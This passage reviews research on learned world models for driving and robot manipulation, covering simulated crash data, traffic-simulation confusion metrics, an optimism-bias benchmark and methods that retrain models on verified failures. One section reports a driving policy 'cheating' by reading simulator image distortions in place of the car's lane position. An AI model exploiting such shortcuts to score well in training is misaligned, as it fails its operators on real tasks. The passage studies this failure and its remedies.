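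Neither feature contradicts the rule that real-looking scenes end safely. The best evidence against that shortcut is that the simulated clips improved the choice between policies in real scenes. In published examples, ReSim also shows the car leaving the road in real-looking scenes when the path requires it. But nobody has counted how often ReSim generates a crash that really happened, as was done for Vista and GEM in the test with 100 accidents.

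The later model PhyGenesis provides a more direct test. In *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise ReSim's simulated data for showing a single camera view, recording only one car's path and not focusing on physical events such as collisions. They selected 9.7 hours of these events from CARLA and trained the model on equal numbers of simulated and real clips. For testing, they changed the look of CARLA clips to match real recordings.

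On clips centred on another car's bad driving, raters preferred the full model 57% of the time and a version without CARLA training data 15% of the time, with the remaining votes going to a third version. If the model had tied crashes to CARLA's graphics, changing those graphics should have removed much of its advantage. On ordinary real driving, the two versions received 36% and 38%, so the simulated data made little difference. However, PhyGenesis is given the paths of the cars involved, so the test shows that it can render a collision but not whether it can predict one. Changing the look of the training clips as well would remove the correlation between crashes and CARLA's graphics from the training data.

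Carmakers now use similar mixtures. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds emergencies from CARLA and from video generators to its real recordings. *SAFER* (2026) uses partly trained driving programs as well as random disturbances, so its data include typical mistakes such as braking late. These mistakes are more realistic than random swerves but may depend more on the situation, which would make the action easier to guess from context.

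### When the tested car stops at a yellow light

A simulator trained only on real traffic can still make mistakes when something outside it controls one of the cars. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict the movements of all road users as seen from above. Such a model normally moves every car, including the one whose driving policy is under test. The researchers instead made that car repeat its recorded path and let the model move the others.

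In one scene, a traffic light turns yellow. When the model controls everything, the tested car drives through without slowing and the car behind follows. In the recording, the tested car stops, but when the researchers impose that stop in the simulation, the simulated car behind fails to react and hits it. A policy trained in this simulator would learn that stopping at a yellow light causes crashes.

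Standard realism scores can miss this error because the model controls both cars. If the two always go through together, the car behind never needs to brake. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge compares simulated traffic with recordings on nine measures, including speed, distance to other objects and collisions, and combines them into one score. Because this score is averaged over cars, it doesn't show which one caused a problem, and it may leave out cars that affect the tested car.

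Schofield and colleagues therefore calculated the score twice for each scene:

Δ = realism with every car simulated − realism with the tested car's real path imposed

They calculated Δ both with and without the tested car in the score. Including the car can hide a problem because its imposed path is exactly right, which raises the second score, but leaving it out can hide a collision with it. They counted a simulation as "confused" if either value of Δ exceeded 0.05.

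| Model | Realism score | Confused simulations |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots, but its confusion rate was more than twice as high. SMART did best on both measures. Its training always continues from recorded positions, so it regularly predicts traffic around cars that it did not move. The other two train on their own rollouts, in which they control every car. When the evaluation also included the cars that influence the tested car, TrafficBots' confusion rate rose to 24.8%.

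Control dropout makes TrafficBots' training more like SMART's by giving each car a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's prediction. This more than halved the confusion rate but barely changed the realism score, so a developer who checked only realism would have seen no reason to use it.

The test imposes only the path the driver actually took, because the recording shows how the others responded to it. The recording can't show how they would have responded to an emergency stop the driver never made. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses a simulator to supply such missing outcomes. For generated video, *ReactDrive* (2026) asks raters to judge other cars' reactions separately from picture quality and from whether the tested car follows its path. *BirdDreams* (2026) lets raters flag a missing reaction as a specific fault.

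### A driving policy that cheats

The American company comma.ai, whose openpilot software steers and controls the speed of ordinary cars, found a shortcut in the policy that learns inside the simulator. A policy trained only to imitate human drivers drifts out of position, because the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. The company therefore trains its policies in simulators, where the car can drift and the policy can learn to bring it back.

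One of these simulators estimates the distance to everything in a real video, then redraws each frame as if the camera had been up to about four metres away. The correct action is to return to the path that the human drove. But redrawing leaves visible distortions that depend on how far the camera has moved from that path.

Suppose the simulated car is half a metre too far left. The policy should steer right based on the car's position in the lane, but it can get the same answer from the distortion in the image. On a real road, the camera image is undistorted even when the car is half a metre too far left. In the simulator, an undistorted image meant that the car was on the human's path, so the policy drives straight on. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "cheating" or "shortcut learning".

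With the lead car, Vista predicts the wrong consequence of an action, which can mislead even a perfect planner. In comma.ai's case, by contrast, the simulator can put the car in the right place and supply the right answer, but the policy still learns to find that answer from the wrong clue. More crash data would not fix this. The policy that braked whenever the dashboard light came on made a similar error, but comma.ai's policy relies on a clue that is absent on a real road.

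The company's remedy is to limit how much information about each image reaches the policy. In an early version, engineers trained a vision network on undistorted video to predict where people drove, with a penalty on the amount of information in its output. Information about distortions didn't help with that task, so training with the penalty favoured leaving it out. The engineers then froze the network and trained the policy in the simulator using only the network's output. Without the penalty, that output had still revealed how the simulator had distorted the image. Goff and colleagues use a limit of about 700 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 256 by 128 pixels takes up nearly 800,000.

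They also built a learned world model to replace the redrawing. It can show other cars moving in response, which redrawn video can't. To make the simulated car return to a good path, they give the model frames from a later point in the recording, a method they call future anchoring. This removes the redrawing distortions, but the generated frames could contain other clues about where the car will end up, which a policy could learn to use.

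The main evidence for the system is that its policies work outside the simulators they were trained in. The team tested them in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator, and on real roads. According to the company's companion post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, openpilot 0.10 includes a policy trained with the world model, and earlier releases used policies trained on redrawn video. A policy that relied entirely on simulator distortions could not correct its position on a real road.

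The team didn't publish a comparison with and without the information limit, so the limit's contribution is unknown. The world model also moves the car less far sideways than commanded, possibly because it learned from recordings of drivers who rarely leave their lane. Limiting what the policy sees would not correct this error.

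## Robot world models that predict success for failing actions

Robots often drop things, but these failures are missing from training data, largely because researchers leave them out. They do so because a policy trained to imitate the failures would learn to repeat them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MIRABENCH* that failed attempts are rare, filtered out or absent in robot datasets. A world model trained on this data can learn to predict that any object the gripper reaches for will end up in the intended place.

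The gripper reaching an object correlates with success when the recordings are cut into short clips. Suppose the gripper reaches an object in 300 of 1,000 clips, an object moves to its intended place in 300, and both happen in 290. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is then log(0.29/0.09), or about 1.2. The correlation doesn't appear across whole demonstrations if every one succeeds, because success then doesn't vary and its PMI with anything else is zero. But a failed grasp also starts with the gripper reaching for the object. The difference between a failed grasp and a successful one is often a detail of the action, such as how firmly the fingers close.

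### A success prior and a weak action term

Yang, Shen and colleagues suggest that a robot world model's predictions have two parts:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) × p_residual(v | o, a)

Here v is the predicted video, o is the first image and a is the sequence of actions. The first term is a "success prior", which depends only on the scene and favours videos in which the task succeeds. The second term adjusts the prediction for the actions.

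Suppose the scene alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure, a 95% probability. If a bad action shifts the odds towards failure by a factor of 6, success is still about 3.2 times as likely as failure, a 76% probability. The model predicts that failure is more likely only if the action term shifts the odds by a factor of more than 19.

This is a hypothesis about what the models have learned, and nobody has found two such parts inside a network. Bayes' rule allows any prediction, even a perfect one, to be written this way, so the substantive claim is that the action term is too weak.

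### Six ways to make a grasp fail

MiraBench, the benchmark introduced in the paper, defines optimism bias as

OB = E[ Y(v̂) | Y(v*) = 0 ]

where v̂ is the predicted video, v* is what would really happen, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. In other words, optimism bias is the share of truly failing actions for which the model shows success. If 40 actions fail and the model shows success for 30 of them, its optimism bias is 75%. A model that always predicted failure would score a perfect 0%, so the measure is only useful alongside a test of normal actions.

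To create failing actions, the team took successful recordings, kept the first image and altered the commands in one of six ways:

| Perturbation | Change to the commands | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halves the left-hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Early release | Cuts the left-hand commands to 2% between 40% and 80% | The object falls in mid-air |
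| Slip while carrying | Runs the left hand ahead of the arm by a quarter of the recording | The hand opens too soon |
| Contact oscillation | Shakes both arms between 25% and 70% | The hand never gets a stable grasp |
| Wrist tilt | Turns both wrists by 0.8 radians (46°) between 15% and 85% | The hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
| Overshoot | Scales up the left arm's commands by 30% between 10% and 75% | The hand goes past the object |

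The nine tasks include picking up fruit, folding cloth and pouring. Each task includes weak grip, early release and one of the other four failure types. Models that take text instead of motor commands receive a description of the failure, such as a robot trying to pick up an apple with only 0.1 newton of force.

The team assumed that these actions fail and didn't test them on a robot or in a physics simulator. A light piece of fruit might stay in the hand even with weaker finger commands. Four of the six changes affect only the left hand or arm, so they would do little in a task that the robot performs with its right hand. By contrast, CureWM, a method for repairing robot world models, uses verified failures.

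Some of the text prompts don't describe a failure. In one, the robot grasps an apple with its wrist bent awkwardly, then moves it to a crate to place it on the bottom shelf. A model that shows the apple on the shelf has followed this prompt correctly.

### Results for 12 model configurations

Annotators made 16,704 judgments about 906 generated videos, according to the main text (an appendix gives 11,495). The team used these judgments to check automatic judges, which then scored 12 model configurations. In the table, optimism bias is 100% minus the published score for preserving failures. "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

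| Model | Input | Object consistency (0–100) | Normal tasks completed | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | commands | 21.3 | 14% | 51.3% |
| DreamDojo 14B | commands | 38.7 | 18% | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | commands | 43.3 | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | commands | 53.0 | 92% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | commands | 30.5 | 68% | 82.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | commands | 30.3 | 54% | 84.6% |
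| Cosmos-GR1 14B | text | 10.3 | 76% | 69.2% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 51.7 | 58% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.2 5B | text | 65.2 | 92% | 43.6% |
| Happy Horse | text | 92.0 | 96% | 43.6% |
| WanX | text | 77.2 | 70% | 53.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 85.7 | 100% | 64.1% |

Optimism bias ranges from 12.8% to 87.2% across the models. All but one of the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model was tested on about 39 altered videos. A difference of five percentage points would therefore correspond to only about two videos.

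The automatic judge's test also differs somewhat from the formula. It compares late frames from the normal and altered videos and reports bias if the object is in the same place or state in most of them, without checking whether the task succeeded. The original DreamDojo 14B completes only 18% of normal tasks, so it is unlikely to have shown success for 87% of failing actions. More likely, the task failed in the same way in many of its normal and altered videos.

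The score therefore measures how often changing the action leaves the outcome unchanged. It should be close to the rate of optimism bias for models that complete most normal tasks, such as DreamDojo-GR1 and Kling, but it can greatly overstate the bias for models that complete few. Annotators who answered both questions for 30 videos from a 2B DreamDojo model saw signs of bias in 25 and a false success in 18.

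The effect of further training on GR-1 recordings somewhat supports the idea of a success prior. The training raised DreamDojo 2B's completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92% and its measured bias from 51.3% to 76.9%. For the 14B model, completion rose from 18% to 92% while measured bias stayed at 87.2%. Since the judge would count a repeated failure as bias, the share of false successes probably rose for both models.

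Making the models larger didn't help. The measured bias was higher for the 14B version in all three pairs of models that take commands. But the largest increase, from 51.3% to 87.2%, was for the original DreamDojo models, which rarely complete a task. The other increases amount to four videos in one pair and less than one video in the other. Larger models weren't reliably better at normal tasks either, and Cosmos-GR1 fell from 68% to 54%.

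Visual quality did not reliably show whether the robot did what it was told. Annotators rated the motion in about 60% of 210 DreamDojo 14B videos as good or excellent, but the robot completed the task in only 30.5%. In two thirds of the failures, it jittered in place without doing anything useful. Across the 12 configurations, object consistency correlated moderately with completing normal tasks (about 0.57) and weakly and negatively with optimism bias (about −0.37). Kling kept objects fairly consistent and completed every normal task, but its optimism bias was 64.1%.

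Models that take text tended to have lower bias. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Cosmos-GR1 14B, which had a bias of 84.6% with commands and 69.2% with text. A text prompt usually names the failure, whereas a model that receives commands has to predict, for example, that weaker finger movements will make the robot drop an apple. Even an explicit prompt doesn't always work. Given a prompt saying that a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, Wan 2.2 showed the robot lifting it cleanly.

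### Why a poor model can look unbiased

Wan 2.1 had by far the lowest bias, but this doesn't prove that it predicts failure correctly. The formula scores a video 0 whenever it shows no recognisable success, whether the robot drops the apple as it should or the apple melts into the table. In one example, Wan 2.1 failed the task even with the normal instruction, so there was no success for the altered video to repeat.

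A fairer measure would include only the cases in which the model shows success for the normal action. Wan 2.1 completed 58% of normal tasks. If all of its biased videos came from those tasks, its bias would rise from 12.8% to about 22%. That is still the lowest of the 12 models, so an inability to show success probably doesn't fully explain its low bias.

A pilot study with human annotators could have helped settle this, but its published figures conflict. Happy Horse's bias is 62.1% in the text but 35.7% in the table beside it. Wan 2.1's bias is 50% in the same table but 3.4% in an appendix. Wan 2.1 also has the lowest visual quality of four models in the first table and the highest of three in the appendix.

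### Realistic failures after training on successes

A model trained on successful demonstrations can still show failures. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, built a world model called Prophet, which predicts 20 frames of video at a time from an image and the robot's next 20 actions. They fine-tuned it on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings. It could generate realistic failures, in which the gripper stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching an object.

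These are selected examples. The team didn't count how often Prophet showed success for a failing action, so its optimism bias is unknown.

There is also indirect evidence from the policies they trained inside Prophet. A separate model gave each rollout a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training compared it with the other rollouts in its group:

advantage = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R + a small constant)

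Training with Prophet raised the success rates of three policies on a real robot by about 25 to 30 percentage points, in one case from 52.1% to 82.1%. Prophet must therefore have shown some failures, often for actions that would really fail. If it had shown success for every action, every advantage would have been zero and the policies would have had nothing to learn from. Prophet could still have had a considerable optimism bias, because a policy can learn even if many failures wrongly appear as successes.

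Prophet's pretraining data also included much more than successful demonstrations. It contained over 31 million sampled trajectories from many kinds of robot. Some came from "play" datasets, in which people move a robot around without a fixed task, so reaching for an object may not lead to a successful grasp. Prophet could have learned from these what happens when a grasp misses, but the team didn't compare its failures with those of a version without pretraining.

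Broad pretraining alone doesn't seem to be enough. DreamDojo belongs to the same family of video models as Prophet and was pretrained on a large collection of human videos, yet it did badly on MiraBench. Prophet may have done better because its pretraining data included the robots' recorded actions.

Prophet's failures may also have been easier to predict. When a gripper stops short, the failure is visible in the arm's path, and the model only has to predict that an object stays put if nothing touches it. Failure from a weak grip is harder to predict because the arm follows the same path as in a successful grasp. Drifting away after contact is a better test, but one or two examples can't show how reliably Prophet predicts it. Running Prophet on MiraBench's weak-grip actions would be a more direct comparison.

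Prophet also produced missed grasps in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. These misses are weaker evidence because the fine-tuning data in at least one LIBERO experiment included trajectories generated by a policy, and those trajectories may well have contained failures.

### Noisy actions in a physics simulator

A physics simulator can confirm which actions really fail. WorldReforge uses simulation to supply failed grasps. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to check a world model that predicts compact descriptions of future images instead of pixels. They added slowly drifting noise to successful action sequences from the block-pushing task Push-T, then ran the same noisy actions in the simulator and in the world model.

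Without noise, the world model reproduced 90.0% of the successes. At a noise level of 0.01, 24.0% of the sequences succeeded in the simulator, but the world model predicted success for 84.8%.

These two figures set a lower limit on the optimism bias. In the simulator, 24.0% of the sequences succeeded and 76.0% failed. Even if the world model correctly predicted every real success, at least 84.8 − 24.0 = 60.8% of all sequences were failures that it predicted would succeed. The bias was therefore at least 60.8/76.0, or 80%.

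The training data already included 500 failed episodes for every 1,000 successful ones, so including failures was not enough. Those failures came from trained agents and may have looked quite different from a successful action sequence with a little noise added. A model can learn that a badly aimed push fails without learning how small an error can make a well-aimed push fail.

Adding noisy trajectories to the training data reduced the number of imagined successes at every noise level tested. At a noise level of 0.2, the gap between predicted and real success rates fell from 22.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Like the random manoeuvres in ReSim's driving data, random noise makes it harder to guess the outcome from the scene alone. But the team didn't test adding the same number of successful trajectories, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

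The original model's gap was much larger with slight noise (60.8 points) than with heavy noise (22.6 points). This fits a success prior that only large action errors can overcome. It would also fit a simpler fault, in which the model treats slightly different actions as the same and so predicts the outcome of the original, successful sequence. Adding slight noise to failing sequences, including some that the noise turns into successes, would help distinguish these explanations. A model with a success prior should be too optimistic about these sequences as well, whereas one that ignores small changes should keep predicting failure.

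Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested how failed attempts affect policies by adding 8,000 failed Push-T trajectories with noisy actions to the training data. The success rate of a policy that imitated the recordings fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. For policies trained inside the world model, the success rate averaged over 15 runs rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, a small gain given that individual runs typically differed from the average by about two points.

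## Repairing robot models with verified failures

The block-pushing experiment could not separate the effect of the failures from that of the extra data. Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of failure data directly. Their method, CureWM, runs altered demonstrations to check whether each one really fails, then trains a released world model further on them. The model keeps its original design and training loss.

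In most of their tests, they repaired a model called Cosmos Policy. Kim, Gao and colleagues (*Cosmos Policy*, 2026) built it by training a video generator on robot demonstrations. A single network proposes the robot's next actions, predicts the resulting camera images and estimates their value, a number that is higher when success is more likely and closer. A planner can then compare several proposed actions and carry out the one with the highest value.

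This works only if good and bad actions receive different values. In the version for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the values hardly differed. Xu and colleagues edited recorded action sequences by freezing them, reversing them or opening both grippers. The reported changes in predicted value were all smaller than 0.01. Nobody ran the edited actions, so the test shows that the model was insensitive to the edits but not how often it was wrong.

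### Altering a demonstration and running it

Suppose a demonstration shows a robot picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. CureWM divides the demonstration into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing, then chooses a moment at which to change the commands. It uses the six types of change that Yang and colleagues used in MiraBench, such as a weak grip or a tilted wrist, each at several strengths from 0.2 to 1.0. Everything before the chosen moment stays the same, so the altered versions are counterfactual branches of one demonstration.

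The simulator or real robot then carries out each version from the original starting position. CureWM adds both the failures and the altered versions that succeed anyway to the original training data. A failure gets a value of 0, while a success gets 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of steps left before the task is complete.

Running the actions was essential because 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences in the main test set (71%) still succeeded. Even at full strength, only 158 of 336 failed, so MiraBench's assumption that such actions fail would often have been wrong here. The outcome can change abruptly with strength. A weak grip caused no failures in 56 attempts at strength 0.4 but caused 40 at strength 0.6.

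Other methods don't require running the actions. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) alter successful actions and have the model generate several videos of what might follow. Training then favours videos that match the commanded movement and look physically plausible. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) score such videos with a reward model trained on people's annotations of defects. But a cup that slips from a loosened grip and a cup that stays in it may both look plausible, and these scores don't establish which would happen.

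CureWM also trains the model without indicating which failures correspond to which successes. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead matches successes with similar-looking failures and adds a loss that pushes each pair's predicted futures apart.

### Two models with low optimism

Xu and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. Value optimism is then the share of failing actions with a value above 0.5, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful ones with a value of 0.5 or less. They also calculate the success-failure value gap,

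Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

where V is the predicted value, x is the situation, and a⁺ and a⁻ are a successful and a failing action in that situation. A gap of zero means that the two kinds of action receive the same value on average.

The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the other rates, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold of 0.5.

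Two invented models, each tested on three successes and three failures, show why optimism alone is a poor guide:

| | Values for successes | Values for failures | Optimism | False alarms | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Model A predicts failure for everything. Model B is more optimistic but ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly.

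### Results on four sets of simulated tasks

LIBERO has four suites of simulated tasks, which vary the goals, layout, objects and task length. CureWM was trained on 2,000 official recordings from all four suites and 822 altered demonstrations, 242 of which failed. The altered demonstrations came only from LIBERO-Goal, the suite that varies the goals. A baseline model was trained for the same number of steps on the official recordings alone. Each cell below gives the baseline first and CureWM second.

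| Suite | Optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False alarms | Robot's task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% | 95.6% → 96.2% |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

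On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline ranked successes and failures no better than chance, while CureWM ranked them correctly about three quarters of the time. However, the 30.2% comes from the best of four CureWM runs. The other three gave 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, so the mean of about 38% is a better estimate of the method's performance.

LIBERO-10 is a real case of Model A. Optimism was only 2.5%, but the model also predicted failure for nearly every success. This is probably because values are multiplied by 0.99 at every step, which gives a certain success a value of only 0.5 from 69 steps away and 0.22 from 150. LIBERO-10 contains the long tasks, so most values would fall below the threshold whatever the robot did. A lower threshold would change both percentages, but with an AUROC of 0.493, no threshold would separate successes from failures well.

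The gain on LIBERO-Goal came mainly from three types of alteration. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early release and from 0.41 to 0.72 for wrist tilts. It barely changed for the other three types, although the baseline already recognised most overshoots. Wrist tilts also accounted for about 70% of the additional false alarms. The model gave a low value to 68.4% of successful movements with a tilted wrist, up from 35.0%, so it may have learned to treat the tilt itself as a sign of failure.

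To see whether the model had learned more than which alterations tend to fail, Xu and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each type and strength of alteration. The average across the 21 groups rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model also distinguished successes from failures when the alteration was the same. It may have done this partly by recognising the task. Weak grips led to 40 or 41 failures out of 56 at each strength from 0.6 upwards, which suggests that many of the successes come from tasks where the robot doesn't have to hold anything.

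Training on one type of failure did not reliably reduce optimism on another. When the team left early release out of the altered training data, optimism on early-release failures still fell, from 51.6% to 22.6% in the less favourable of two starting groups. When the team left out wrist tilts, optimism on them rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in one group and fell from 83.3% to 75.0% in the other. Only 53 of the 484 failures started from demonstrations missing from the official data, so the test scenes were also fairly familiar. Optimism on those 53 fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

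### Which failures and successes help?

CureWM added new recordings as well as failures, so its advantage could have come from either. The team therefore collected ordinary failures by having Cosmos Policy attempt the LIBERO-Goal tasks 8,000 times, of which 238 attempts failed. They trained one model on 140 of these policy failures and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number of failures from each task. Both models were also trained on the official data and the same 580 altered successes.

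The table includes this comparison and several others. The values are averages over the 484 test failures and their successful counterparts.

| Added to the official data | Training steps | Optimism | Value of failures | Value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,500 | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 policy failures | 7,500 | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 altered failures | 7,500 | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |
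| Repeats of existing failures | 17,500 | 78.3% | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.004 |
| Altered failures only | 17,500 | 49.0% | 0.441 | 0.593 | 0.152 |
| Altered failures, successes from other demonstrations | 17,500 | 60.1% | 0.495 | 0.603 | 0.107 |
| Full CureWM | 17,500 | 30.2% | 0.300 | 0.582 | 0.282 |

Policy failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but they lowered the values of successes almost as much as those of failures. Altered failures mainly lowered the values of failures. This may be partly because each altered failure shares its opening actions with a success, so the model has to use the later actions to tell the two apart. About half of the policy failures had a matching success from the same starting state, but the robot's actions differed from the first step.

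However, the test favours the altered demonstrations, because all 484 test failures came from the same six types of alteration as the training failures. The policy's own mistakes may look quite different. Testing both models on new policy failures would show whether altered failures are more useful in general or only on this test.

Up-sampling, a form of reweighting that repeats existing examples, had almost no effect. The official data already contained 300 failed attempts, which the team repeated to make 822 extra records, as many as CureWM adds. Optimism remained at 78.3%, so a shortage of failures in the training mix was not the whole problem. Reweighting may still help in other cases, because the existing failures differ from CureWM's in their tasks and variety as well as in how they arose.

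Without the altered successes, every altered action in the added data leads to failure, so a model could learn that any departure from a demonstration fails. Removing the altered successes raised optimism to 43.4% and 49.0% in two runs, compared with 30.2% to 43.0% for the full method. Replacing them with altered successes from other demonstrations gave 44.8% and 60.1%. These results support keeping successes and failures from the same demonstration, but the best run without altered successes was only 0.4 points worse than the worst run of the full method.

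Another version labelled all 822 altered recordings as failures, including the 580 successes. It scored better than CureWM on optimism for the failures used in training (10.3% against 16.9%), but it gave successful actions there an average value of only 0.147. On the test failures, its optimism was 57.9% and its gap 0.103, so the incorrect labels had made the model pessimistic without making it good at recognising failure.

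### Cups and cubes on a real arm

Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World, which predicts video from a robot's actions but gives no value. They compared each predicted final image with photographs of what happened after a successful and a failing action, using

s = distance to the failure image − distance to the success image

A network first converts the images into compact descriptions, and the distance is the mean squared difference between these descriptions. A positive s means the prediction looks more like success.

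A Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. After learning the scene from successful demonstrations, the model predicted a success-like image for 65 of 71 verified failures. The team then trained a baseline on 31 additional successful recordings, and CureWM on the same recordings plus 90 failures and 24 altered successes. In two rounds of tests on demonstrations kept out of training, the baseline predicted success-like images for 27 of 30 failing actions, while CureWM did so for 10 and a second CureWM model for 12.

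In the first round, CureWM scored failing actions much lower than the baseline did (an average of −0.027 versus 0.184) but successful actions only slightly lower (0.224 versus 0.249), so it had not simply shifted towards predicting failure in general. Adding only the 24 altered successes to the baseline left all 15 failures in that round looking like successes. However, CureWM still had more training data, with 145 recordings compared with 55 for this version of the baseline.

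The model could also have achieved much of the improvement by learning to predict failure whenever the finger commands were altered. All 24 altered attempts that succeeded were wrist tilts, and at the strengths tested, a weak grip, early release or slip while carrying always led to failure. Weaker alterations that sometimes let the robot keep hold of the cup would test whether the model had learned how much grip the cup needs.

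To check the distance measure, three volunteers watched predicted videos without knowing which model had made them. They saw success in the videos for 8 of 15 failing actions before repair, and for none with CureWM. The distance measure had counted 13 and 6. The volunteers confirmed the improvement, but their answers suggest that the measure overstates how often a video shows success. They also judged each model's videos for five successful actions, and saw success in three before repair and all five after it. They didn't see the baseline's videos, so their ratings can't separate the effect of the failures from that of further training.

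The repair did not carry over to picking up a coloured cube. Training on altered cube demonstrations reduced the average score for failing actions by 0.025 relative to the baseline, but when the model was first repaired on cups, the score rose by 0.007. The evidence for Ctrl-World in simulation was weaker too. It predicted success-like outcomes for 6 of 10 failures that were new to it, down from 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

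### Better prediction and worse control

Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training on failures can affect both. Xu and colleagues tested this in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. They first added altered recordings of grasping tasks, then a larger set that included drawers and doors. They calculated AUROC on 225 attempts not used in training. They calculated the value gap using altered actions that nobody ran, so it measures only how strongly the model responds to a change.

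| Altered recordings added | Training steps | AUROC | Value gap | Drawers opened | Double doors closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | – | 0.634 | 0.017 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping | 5,000 | 0.674 | 0.067 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Grasping | 20,000 | 0.677 | 0.034 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Grasping, drawers and doors | 5,000 | 0.839 | 0.030 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Grasping, drawers and doors | 20,000 | 0.780 | 0.019 | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
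| Grasping, without learning failed actions | 5,000 | 0.662 | 0.031 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The first repair quadrupled the value gap and made the robot much worse at opening drawers. The larger set gave the best failure detection, but the robot still did slightly worse than before. In the last row, the model learned what the failed actions led to but did not learn to produce them. This restored its performance on doors and helped a little with drawers, which suggests that imitating failures caused some of the damage. Longer training might also have caused some of the damage, because the table has no model trained for longer on the official data alone. On LIBERO, training for longer on the official data alone lowered average task success from 98.7% to 96.8%, and CureWM's average was 96.6%.

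Using separate copies for acting and predicting avoids this conflict. Kim and colleagues had already done this with Cosmos Policy, keeping the original copy to propose actions and training another on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, to predict the results of those actions. Choosing the proposal with the highest predicted value raised the average score on two difficult ALOHA tasks by 12.5 points. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit when they used their repaired model to choose among proposals in RoboCasa.

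Those 648 attempts came from policies acting on their own, the kind of data that did poorly in the LIBERO comparison. The two results are compatible because a planner only has to compare actions that its policy proposes, and the policy's own mistakes may be the most relevant examples. In *FACT*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) also trained on policies' failed attempts, and report that their robots performed better as they added more of them. Their model has a different design, so their result doesn't show that CureWM's data would produce the same gain.

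### A low value beside a picture of success

Even when the repaired Cosmos Policy gives a failing action a low value, its predicted image may still show the action succeeding. On 231 LIBERO-Goal failures, CureWM reduced value optimism from 72.7% to 28.1%, but the share of success-like images fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. For wrist tilts, 81.6% of the images still looked like success, although only 24.5% of the values were optimistic. A planner that uses the value could reject these actions, but a policy trained inside the predicted video would be given the wrong result.

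A model can also predict failure for the wrong reason. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let policies act inside seven world models and compared their failures with those in simulators and on a real robot. In one example, the policy dropped a cloth on the real robot but reached for the basket in the world model. Both attempts count as failures, but an engineer would fix them differently. All seven models, including the one that best tracked the policies' overall success rates, were also poor at showing which policies tend to fail at which stage of a task.

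CureWM trains on recorded images of each failure, but its original loss gives no special weight to the small part of the image where the gripper touches the object. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a success or failure label doesn't show how the object moved, and they use a simulator to supply that information.

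## Simulated grasp failures and the motion of objects

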